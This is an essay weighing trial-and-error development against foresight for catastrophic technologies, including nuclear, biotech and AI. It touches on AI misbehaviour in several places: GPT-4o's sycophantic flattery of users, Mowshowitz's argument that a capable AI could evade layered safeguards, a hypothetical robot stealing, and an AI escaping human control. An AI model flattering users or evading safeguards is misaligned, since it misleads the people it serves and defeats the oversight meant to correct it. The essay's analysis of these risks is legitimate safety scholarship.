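# Whether rapid iteration is adequate for technologies that could cause catastrophe

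## Trial and error, irreversible failure and the technologies in dispute

Most technology improves by trial and error, also called iteration. Engineers build a version, people use it, it fails in a way nobody foresaw, and the engineers correct the design and try again. This works only if someone survives the failure and can still change the technology that failed.

On 25 April 2025 the AI company OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about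 a day.

Viking 1 was an American lander that had been working on Mars since 1976. In November 1982, controllers sent it a software update meant to spare its ageing battery. According to Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including an update to fix the mistake. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) spent months sending commands based on studies of what might have gone wrong. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports their conclusion that contact was probably lost for good.

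Both failures began with a well-meant software update. Engineers could still repair ChatGPT afterwards, but the Viking update cut off the contact they needed to repair the lander. Losing the lander hurt nobody, but some technologies might fail just as irreversibly and harm millions of people, or everyone. Is rapid iteration an adequate way to develop those technologies?

### What iteration consists of

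The ChatGPT episode includes every step of the method. OpenAI built a new version by combining several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It released the version first to a small group of users and then to everyone, and observed the failure over two days of monitoring. Its early assessment of the cause was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal (the score that training pushes a model to raise), which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI corrected the fault by restoring the old version, and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks for later versions.

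The release exposed a problem that earlier testing had missed. The automated tests and a small user trial had produced good results. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

Iteration is rapid when the developer releases a version early, knowing it is incomplete, and keeps each cycle short. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes this practice in the safety policies of AI companies. These policies often take the form of if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Carnegie compares them to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to find problems and improve it. The alternative was research that could take decades to mature. Carnegie also concedes that older industries do not usually manage risk this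 way.

### Catastrophe, and what makes a failure final

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risk is a narrower category. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risks* (2002) separates such outcomes from "endurable" ones, which include a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

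People who argue about dangerous technology often run together four properties that come apart in practice.

Large harm is the most obvious problem, but it does not by itself stop iteration from working. A disaster can kill a great many people and still leave investigators, records and a design that engineers can change, so people can learn from it.

Irreversible harm need not be large; the loss of Viking 1 was small but final. A failure counts as irreversible here if nobody can undo the harm or correct the design in time to matter. Irreversibility also depends on whose point of view one takes. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Yudkowsky grants that the loss of a space probe is final for the mission but not for humanity, which can build other probes. An existential catastrophe would leave no wider group to learn from the failure.

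Harm can also spread before anyone notices it. Bostrom's example is an engineered virus that combines high mortality with long latency, so people pass it on well before they fall ill. Each step of the trial-and-error loop might still be possible in principle, but people would notice the harm too late to limit it.

Last, some technologies are hard to withdraw once they are released, whether or not they have caused harm. OpenAI could restore the old ChatGPT because it controlled the service. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Published knowledge cannot be recalled either, so even if a laboratory destroys a virus, others can still read the method for making it.

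A technology may have any combination of these, and the combination matters more than the size of the worst case because it determines which step of the loop fails.

### The technologies in dispute

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, worried about nuclear weapons and control of the climate, wrote that technology had begun to "affect the earth as an entity". Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* The description fits the following cases, because in each one at least some people fear that the effects of a mistake in one place would spread beyond it.

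Nuclear weapons are the oldest case. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this is impossible, and the lasting danger has been war between states with large arsenals. Nuclear reactors are also part of the dispute, though the danger they pose is smaller. A reactor accident can do severe and long-lived damage but, as Bostrom says, cannot destroy the planet.

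Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that people have made more contagious or deadly, on purpose or by accident. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones. Mirror-image organisms, which do not exist yet, would be microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those of natural life. Biologists worry that immune systems and natural predators would largely fail to recognise them.

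High-energy physics experiments smash particles together in accelerators. Some people have feared that a collision might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists have examined and rejected these fears, so the main question is how much confidence such an analysis deserves.

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the Earth's climate, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Because there is only one atmosphere, a full-scale trial would amount to deployment.

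Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Fears include people using these systems to do enormous damage, and systems with badly chosen goals that nobody can stop. People disagree about whether AI belongs on the list. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay against treating AI as a future superintelligence, ranks catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) as by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

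### Acting before the harm and acting after it

There are broadly two ways to protect against a danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing it, while resilience means absorbing the harm, recovering and learning from it. The distinction comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) reproduces the book's definitions, in which anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", such as a ban on certain medicines, and resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers.

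Resilience and iteration are closely related, and *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) quotes Wildavsky linking the two. They are still distinct, because a company can iterate quickly without being able to survive a bad failure, and a city can stockpile vaccine without iterating.

Resilience also requires preparation before disaster arrives. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, list tools such as product recalls, stockpiles, backup systems and kill switches, all of which somebody has to set up in advance. They place resilience among four approaches to governing new technology. Risk analysis (measuring the danger, then reducing it to an acceptable level) and precaution (restricting the technology until someone has shown it to be safe enough) both operate before harm. Liability, which makes the injurer pay, and resilience operate after it. Marchant and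 Stevens favour shifting much of the burden to resilience, but they consider the case for precaution much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible.

### Two senses of probability, and expected value

Anyone who acts before the harm occurs has to judge how likely it is, and "likely" has two meanings. Probability as frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. A car insurer knows roughly how many drivers in a thousand will crash this year because it has records of many drivers. Probability as degree of belief, or subjective probability, is how strongly a person expects something, given their evidence. It can apply to an event that has never happened and can happen only once.

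Before the first atomic test, some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. There were no earlier tests from which to estimate how often this would happen, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people who did not yet know this had to assign the outcome some probability and could act only on what they knew.

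More research can resolve some subjective probabilities but hardly changes others. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts astronomers' estimate in early 2025 of about a 2% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade. Further measurement settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit the Earth, but no measurement available today will show whether there will be a nuclear war.

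Expected value combines probabilities with stakes. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose that releasing a new organism would save 1,000 lives if it behaves as designed and cost 200,000 if it does not (the figures are invented). If the chance of misbehaviour is 1%, then

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 200,000 = 990 − 2,000 = −1,010 lives.

On this measure the release is a mistake, although it would turn out well ninety-nine times in a hundred. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 1%, the sum becomes 999 − 200 = +799, and the release looks like a good idea. The decision therefore depends on which of these figures is closer to the true risk. Ten similar releases in a row would pass without trouble about 90% of the time at the higher risk and 99% of the time at the lower one, so a developer with ten successes has learned almost nothing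 about which risk they face.

### The main positions

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. The same dilemma arises for the other technologies, and there are roughly four responses to it.

One approach is to iterate and build resilience. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive as a sudden jump, and held back an early model, GPT-2, partly for that reason. It came to expect a continuous series of systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, a practice it calls iterative deployment. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also recommends resilience, because nobody can ascertain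 AI's risks well before deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's account, which he thought tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

Others would analyse a technology's risks before building it. Bostrom took this view of existential risks in 2002, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) offers a procedure for AI. Standing teams would write detailed catastrophic scenarios (the model is a caesium-137 car bomb in Atlanta), and insurers and risk analysts would separately estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The two groups would then revise their work in response to each other's, so the procedure still iterates, but on scenarios and estimates instead of the technology itself. The difficulty is that experts dispute both the shape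 of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the numbers that go into them, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes.

A middle position permits trials only within limits set beforehand by analysis. Marchant and Stevens describe a moderate reading of precaution along these lines, in which a technology advances step by step. OpenAI has moved in this direction with *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the rival company Anthropic said on the same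 day that it was delaying a training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The remaining position is not to build the technology at all. After studying industrial accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow recommended abandoning systems in which the parts interact in ways operators cannot follow and trouble spreads from one part to others too fast for anyone to step in. Cooke notes in a survey of disaster research that other scholars consider this advice too fatalistic. Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion about a hypothetical cheap, easy recipe for mass destruction against which no defence works. If such a recipe exists, he thinks the only protection is probably to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Some campaign groups already read the precautionary principle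 as requiring bans or moratoria on many emerging technologies. Marchant and Stevens reply that such a ban also ends any opportunity to learn about the technology.

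## The case for trial and error, and what caution costs

Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety on the objection that a ban stops people from learning, and later defenders of trial and error mostly repeat parts of that theory. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) made the argument in a letter to *American Scientist*, written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988) presented it in full.

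### Wildavsky's argument

Wildavsky starts by claiming that nobody can list in advance everything a new technology will do. According to Short, Wildavsky calls this the principle of uncertainty. To anticipate a danger, people need either experience of it or a theory that predicts it. If they rule out experience as too risky, they have only theory, and they can use it to come up with endless conceivable harms, most of which will never happen. Proving that none of them will happen means eliminating one hypothesis after another, at great expense.

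Wildavsky adds that the same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, which he called the axiom of connectedness. A drug that cures most patients may poison a few, and a regulator who bans it to protect the few takes the cure away from everyone else. A ban can also push people towards something worse. In an example of his, described in a profile on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans slightly toxic chemicals with a long record of use, and manufacturers may then turn to substitutes they know much less about.

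Wildavsky thought that people discover safety mostly by using things. First models are rarely reliable, but users find the faults, makers fix them, and the next generation benefits. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. He opposed what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new until they can guarantee it will do no harm, and said the steam engine would never have passed it.

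The rule can also keep more dangerous products in use. Suppose, using invented figures, that a common pesticide poisons 100 farm workers a year, and a new one would poison 10 but might have an unforeseen side effect. A regulator who demands proof of harmlessness keeps the new pesticide off the market, and 90 more workers are poisoned each year than if it had replaced the old one.

The premise that matters most for catastrophic technologies is the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a system stays stable as a whole because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When an airline goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose money and other airlines take over its routes. If a government shields every part from risk, the whole loses its ability to adapt to new dangers. Backup parts and competing firms work because they divide the risk, but Wildavsky added the condition that a backup must not fail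 for the same reason as the thing it backs up. Short calls this condition critical because in large systems with tightly linked parts, one failure tends to set off others.

Wildavsky also held that wealth protects people from dangers nobody predicted. In an Econlib article, he and Adam Wildavsky describe resilience as a stock of general resources, such as knowledge, money, energy and organisation, that a society can use against whatever problem arises. Their evidence is mostly historical. The American death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people in 1900–04 to 22 in 2003, and infant deaths fell from 140 per 1,000 live births in 1900 to 7 in 2002. They also cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every workplace hazard would.

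Heavy precaution might even make the worst accidents worse. In his letter, Wildavsky reasoned that the cost of guarding against everything drives out small producers and leaves a few large organisations, which all respond to a surprise in the same way. Accidents become rarer, but when one happens, society has already spent its reserves on prevention.

The historical part of this argument is the weakest. Wildavsky inferred that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the new things must do more good than harm. Short objects that many of those hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that a less active government might never have set up. Rich countries tend to have both more innovation and more regulation, so falling death rates alone cannot show which of the two made people safer. The argument also adds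 up benefits and harms across a whole society with little attention to who gets which, even though the people hurt by a trial are often not the people who chose to run it.

The logical part of the case is stronger. Some facts about a technology can be learned only by using it, so a rule that forbids use until those facts are known would forbid it permanently.

### When Wildavsky favoured prevention

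According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it. When either condition was missing, he leaned towards resilience, because a preventive measure based on a bad forecast can itself do harm. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* sums up the requirements for anticipation as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". Hurricanes come close to meeting them, because forecasters can predict roughly where and when one will arrive, and the authorities know that evacuation saves lives.

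*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), an earlier work about government, uses a different test. Wildavsky and Weiner observed that most decisions react to what has already happened. But they imagined a society whose institutions were so discredited, or whose surroundings seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. They wrote that in that situation "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

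In the 1988 book, the choice between anticipation and resilience depends on how much people know, while in the 1978 article it depends on whether they could recover from a failure. The difference matters little for a hurricane, but Wildavsky's two tests give opposite advice about a technology that might kill everyone in some way nobody can yet describe. People know too little about such a technology to meet the book's conditions for anticipation, which points to resilience. Yet they could not recover from the failure, which by the article's reasoning points to anticipation. Engineered organisms and very capable AI both raise this problem.

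In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky said he would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He opposed holding nuclear power to a standard of zero error, but he would want to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. He wanted a variety of energy sources so that, whatever happened to one, the others could carry on. He was therefore willing to restrict a technology before anything went wrong, once too much depended on it.

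### Small steps and correctable choices

The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a political version of the case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He defended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a reformer changes one institution, compares the result with what they expected, and corrects any mistakes. He contrasted this with utopian or holistic engineering, which remakes a whole society to a plan. Popper objected partly that if a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result, so nobody learns much from the failure. He also argued that the planners have so much at stake in the plan that they are tempted to silence the people who complain about it.

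This supports trial and error, but it equally supports keeping the trials small. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users is a small-scale example of why larger trials are harder to learn from. OpenAI had made several changes at once and had to work out afterwards how they had interacted.

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why small early trials may still not be enough. When a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody on the commission could have foreseen what cars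 would do to cities, and by the time anyone could see it, the cities had been built around cars.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that remain correctable, because he thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. They can ask how soon a fault would appear, how much it would cost to fix, and whether an alternative would still be available. By these tests, many small units that take a year to build are better than a huge plant that takes ten years to build and forty to pay for itself, because the plant's owners commit to the design long before they learn whether it was a good one.

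People can follow this advice without predicting how a technology will fail. They only have to judge whether it could be changed or withdrawn afterwards, which is often much easier. For example, a company can more easily correct an AI model it runs on its own computers than one whose weights it has published, whatever the model turns out to do. But the correctable design may be more expensive or less capable, and a competitor may not bother with it. The advice also counts against some technologies from the start, such as self-replicating organisms, which would be almost impossible to correct once they had spread in the wild.

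### The record of commercial aviation

Commercial flying is the strongest evidence that people can make a deadly technology safe by learning from its failures. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight. It fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977, to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008 to 2017, and to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, roughly a 39-fold drop overall.

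Aircraft designers learned from the failures of the Comet, the first jet airliner. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea near Elba and tested the body of another Comet in a tank of water. They raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until the metal tore at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall. The cause was metal fatigue, and later designers built their cabins to withstand it.

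Several things made it possible to learn from the Comet crashes. The crashes killed dozens of people, but the industry survived, and engineers had wreckage to examine and other Comets to test. Operators could ground the fleet, and one crash did not cause the next. Airlines today also make tens of millions of flights a year, so rare faults turn up and engineers can check whether a repair has worked.

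Even under these conditions, a lesson can come late. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led the flight software of a Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down until the plane crashed. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after the same thing happened to another 737 MAX in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Aviation also did not become safer through trial and error alone. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, and much of that work is imagining what could break. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, lists early aviation among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, and attributes the end of such races to regulation that made companies bear the cost of their own accidents. The fall in deaths is therefore evidence for iteration combined with a good deal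 of anticipation, in a technology whose worst ordinary accident kills a few hundred people.

### The same argument for AI

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, as it stood in early 2025, depends on progress being gradual enough for the lessons of one model to apply to the next. The company calls those lessons useful but not definitive. It does not believe it can predict every problem from theory, and it adds that early release gives society time to adjust and gets the benefits to the public sooner. OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

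In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised much of OpenAI's document and agreed that releasing models step by step was sensible for the time being. But he disagreed with what he took to be its assumption that AI will remain a tool that people direct. He expected competition to push people out of decisions as soon as they slowed the system down. He also doubted that the economy would keep its familiar form, with property, basic rights and the necessities of life more or less secure.

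Mowshowitz's most important objection is that progress may not be smooth. A safeguard might work on every model up to a certain level of ability and then stop working, quite possibly on a model capable enough to make the failure dangerous. OpenAI's answer is to stack several safeguards in case one fails. Mowshowitz replies that the skills an AI would need to get round one safeguard would mostly get it round the others too. If he is right, a capable enough AI would violate Wildavsky's condition that backups must not all fail for the same reason.

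OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to its old expectation of a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, denies this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the company released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment. Mowshowitz similarly argues that nobody knew at the time what people would do with GPT-2, and that a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still withdraw the model. If Brundage and Mowshowitz are right, the fact that nothing bad happened doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to be careful. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

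Nolan also reports a more practical doubt from Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from anything it has deployed before. Popper would have recognised the problem, since a company can learn less about its next release from the last one when the change between them is large.

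*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises the trial and error that happens when organisations decide whether to trust a model with important work, more than when a company releases it. The essay argues that a business will not hand serious decisions to a system that has failed at minor ones. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor find some support in self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed cautiously, leads the market. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

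Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that favour resilience over nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. If nonproliferation succeeded, everyone would depend on a few models, and a flaw in one would expose all its users, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences at the points attackers target. For example, email filters and safer browsers do more against phishing than training a model never to write a deceptive email, since the model cannot distinguish a phishing email from legitimate marketing.

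Critics sometimes overlook how much the essay concedes. It leaves out military AI, and it admits that some measures that build resilience, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. It recommends pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is hard to apply to open release because nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed course could restrict only later models. Collingridge's test therefore counts against open release, although it favours most of the essay's other proposals, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

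Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses computer security to show what resilience can do. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, who had better access to their own systems, and programmers learned to find and patch flaws more quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that the change was painless. For a while attackers had the advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The argument for resilience requires that society can absorb such losses and repair the systems afterwards, as it did in this case.

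They also explain that governments have put little into resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies may need only an executive order. A government that declines to restrict AI could therefore easily end up with neither restrictions nor resilience.

### What delay costs

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle itself. In its strong form, the principle requires society to act against any possible risk to health or the environment, even if the evidence is weak. Sunstein objects that every option carries such risks, including doing nothing. If a country refuses nuclear power, it may burn more coal, which also kills people. If a regulator holds back a new drug, some patients may die of the disease it treats. Applied consistently, the principle forbids the technology,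 a ban on it, and everything in between. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

Weaker versions of the precautionary principle avoid this problem. San Francisco adopted one in 2003. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wildavskys complain in their Econlib article that such a rule lets its supporters avoid asking whether the remedy does harm. But the city can still compare the harm a measure might do with the harm it might prevent, because the rule only stops it from treating scientific uncertainty as enough reason to wait. Sunstein himself kept a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

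Some of the harm caution does is hard to measure in lives. The Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up describes how the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for restrictions that fall on people who have done no harm, or that the executive branch imposes without the normal lawmaking process.

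For existential risk, an economic model allows a direct comparison between the danger of building something and the danger of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the hazard rate, written δ. This is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe will occur, given that none has occurred yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk for that period, and the probability of surviving to date t is

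S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

If the hazard rate stays at 0.2% a year for ten years, the cumulative risk is 0.02 and the survival probability is e^−0.02, or 98.0%.

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on what technology a society has, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Each level of technology then adds its hazard rate, multiplied by the time the society spends there, to the total hazard. A society that spends 50 years at a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year has a 90.5% chance of surviving it, compared with 95.1% if it spends only 25 years there. Stopping at the dangerous stage is the worst choice, because at a constant 0.2% the chance of survival drops to 13.5% after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero. A temporary speed-up may raise the danger in the short run by bringing on the risky stage sooner, but it cannot raise the total hazard.

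This result is weaker than it may look, because risk depends on safety measures as well as technology. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances, technology can outpace them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a case in which acceleration makes a finite cumulative risk infinite, so that catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The case for acceleration is stronger if a government chooses its safety policy optimally, because richer people have more to lose from a catastrophe and feel the cost of preventing one less, so they spend more on safety. It is unclear how close any real government comes to this optimum.

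The larger limitation is that developing a technology can itself be dangerous, as with research on new viruses or switching on an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each step of progress carries a fixed risk, going faster does not directly change the total, since society takes the same steps either way. If running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, going faster adds to the danger. With transition risk included in the model, the overall effect of acceleration is ambiguous. The case for speed is strongest for dangers like an existing nuclear arsenal, which is mainly a state risk. It is weaker for the first AI able to escape human control, which is central to the AI dispute and would mainly be a transition risk.

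A decision about delay usually involves both kinds of risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a technology would cut the background risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1% a year. Over ten years, the chance of survival is e^−0.01, or 99.0%, with the technology and e^−0.02, or 98.0%, without it. Leaving aside any danger from the technology itself, a ten-year delay therefore lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

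Now suppose that introducing the technology carries a one-off 5% risk of catastrophe, and that ten years of research would reduce this to 3%.

Go ahead now: 0.95 × 0.990 = 94.1%

Wait ten years: 0.97 × 0.980 = 95.1%

Waiting is better by about one percentage point. If the research would reduce the one-off risk only to 4.5%, waiting gives 0.955 × 0.980, or 93.6%, and going ahead is better. The break-even point is about 4%, so delay has to cut the technology's own risk by roughly one percentage point just to match going ahead. Ten years in which nobody does the safety work would be a pure loss.

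The answer depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk were ten times smaller, falling from 0.02% to 0.01% a year, the same delay would add only a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and modest safety research would justify it. Anyone who argues for speed on these grounds needs to say what present danger the technology would remove and how large it is.

### If nobody is left to learn

The standard reply is that no one would be left to learn from an existential catastrophe. Wildavsky's examples are steam engines, drugs and reactors, whose failures injure some people while others investigate. His historical evidence has the same limitation. It is evidence only about survivable mistakes, because a society that had made an unsurvivable one would not be here to record it.

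The reply most weakens the rule of sacrifice, which assumes that one part can fail while the rest adapts. That is true of airlines but not of an engineered pandemic that reaches every country, or an AI that nobody can switch off, because one laboratory's or company's failure would be a failure for everyone. Wildavsky's argument does not justify such a trial, and his remarks on unrecoverable difficulties and on limiting nuclear power suggest that he would not have supported one either.

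Catastrophes that leave survivors are a harder case. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would still leave a society able to learn from it. Resilience would therefore keep much of its value, because stockpiles, spare capacity and varied systems would save lives during the disaster and help afterwards. But one would have to be very confident in the benefits of a trial to accept a disaster on that scale as a way to learn.

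Much of the case for trial and error does not depend on surviving the worst failure, so the reply does not affect it. Existing dangers keep killing people while a new technology is delayed, and anyone proposing delay has to count those deaths, as in the calculation above. Sunstein's objection to a precaution that forbids everything still holds. Theory still misses things that use would reveal, which is a reason to run as many trials as possible on components, on weaker versions and in places where a failure would stay contained. Almost all of Popper's and Collingridge's advice still applies, because they recommended small steps and correctable choices.

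The reply removes the presumption that a trial may go ahead until someone shows that it will do harm. An aircraft's first crash can supply that evidence, but if a technology's first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, the evidence has to come from another source.

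## When a technology cannot be made safe by learning from its failures

This problem was the first reason Bostrom gave for treating existential risks as a separate kind of danger. He wrote in 2002 that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. They have to foresee the threat and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

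He makes the argument in a few lines. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers. (Definition)
2. Trial and error uses each failure to prevent the next. (Definition)
3. So nobody can manage existential catastrophes by learning from the catastrophes themselves. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. Some things that people do, or may soon do, could cause an existential catastrophe. (Factual claim)
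5. Smaller failures will not teach people enough to prevent the first one. (Factual claim)
6. People can foresee at least some of these catastrophes and prevent them. (Factual claim)
7. So people should manage existential risks by foresight and prevention. (Conclusion)

Most of the paper argues that such catastrophes are possible. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but he calls this his subjective opinion.

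He says much less about smaller failures, although the conclusion depends on them. In a footnote he grants that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Yet many of the causes of an unprecedented catastrophe can be familiar. Nobody has fought an all-out nuclear war, but false alarms in early-warning systems have shown how one could begin by accident.

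If people could neither learn from these catastrophes nor predict them, they would have to choose between giving up the technology and accepting the risk.

Bostrom argues that governments should not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because that demonstration "might itself be the end". In the extreme case of a country that insists on developing a technology that would very probably destroy everyone, he would accept a pre-emptive attack to stop it. Such an attack would be a terrible mistake if smaller accidents would have given enough warning.

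### Five conditions for learning from a failure

Learning can break down long before anyone goes extinct. For a failure to make the next version safer, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Investigators can find its cause.
3. Someone survives who can act on what they find.
4. They correct the fault before the next serious exposure to it.
5. The lesson still applies to the next version.

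| | Aircraft crash | Leaded petrol | Reactor accident | Escaped self-spreading organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | At once | After decades | Usually within days | Perhaps only after it has spread |
| Cause found | Usually | Slowly | Usually | Often |
| Someone survives to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the organism |
| Corrected in time | Usually | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Lesson carries over | Yes, between similar designs | Partly | Partly | Partly |

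Commercial aircraft usually meet all five conditions. The Boeing 737 MAX was an exception because its second crash came before Boeing had corrected the fault behind the first.

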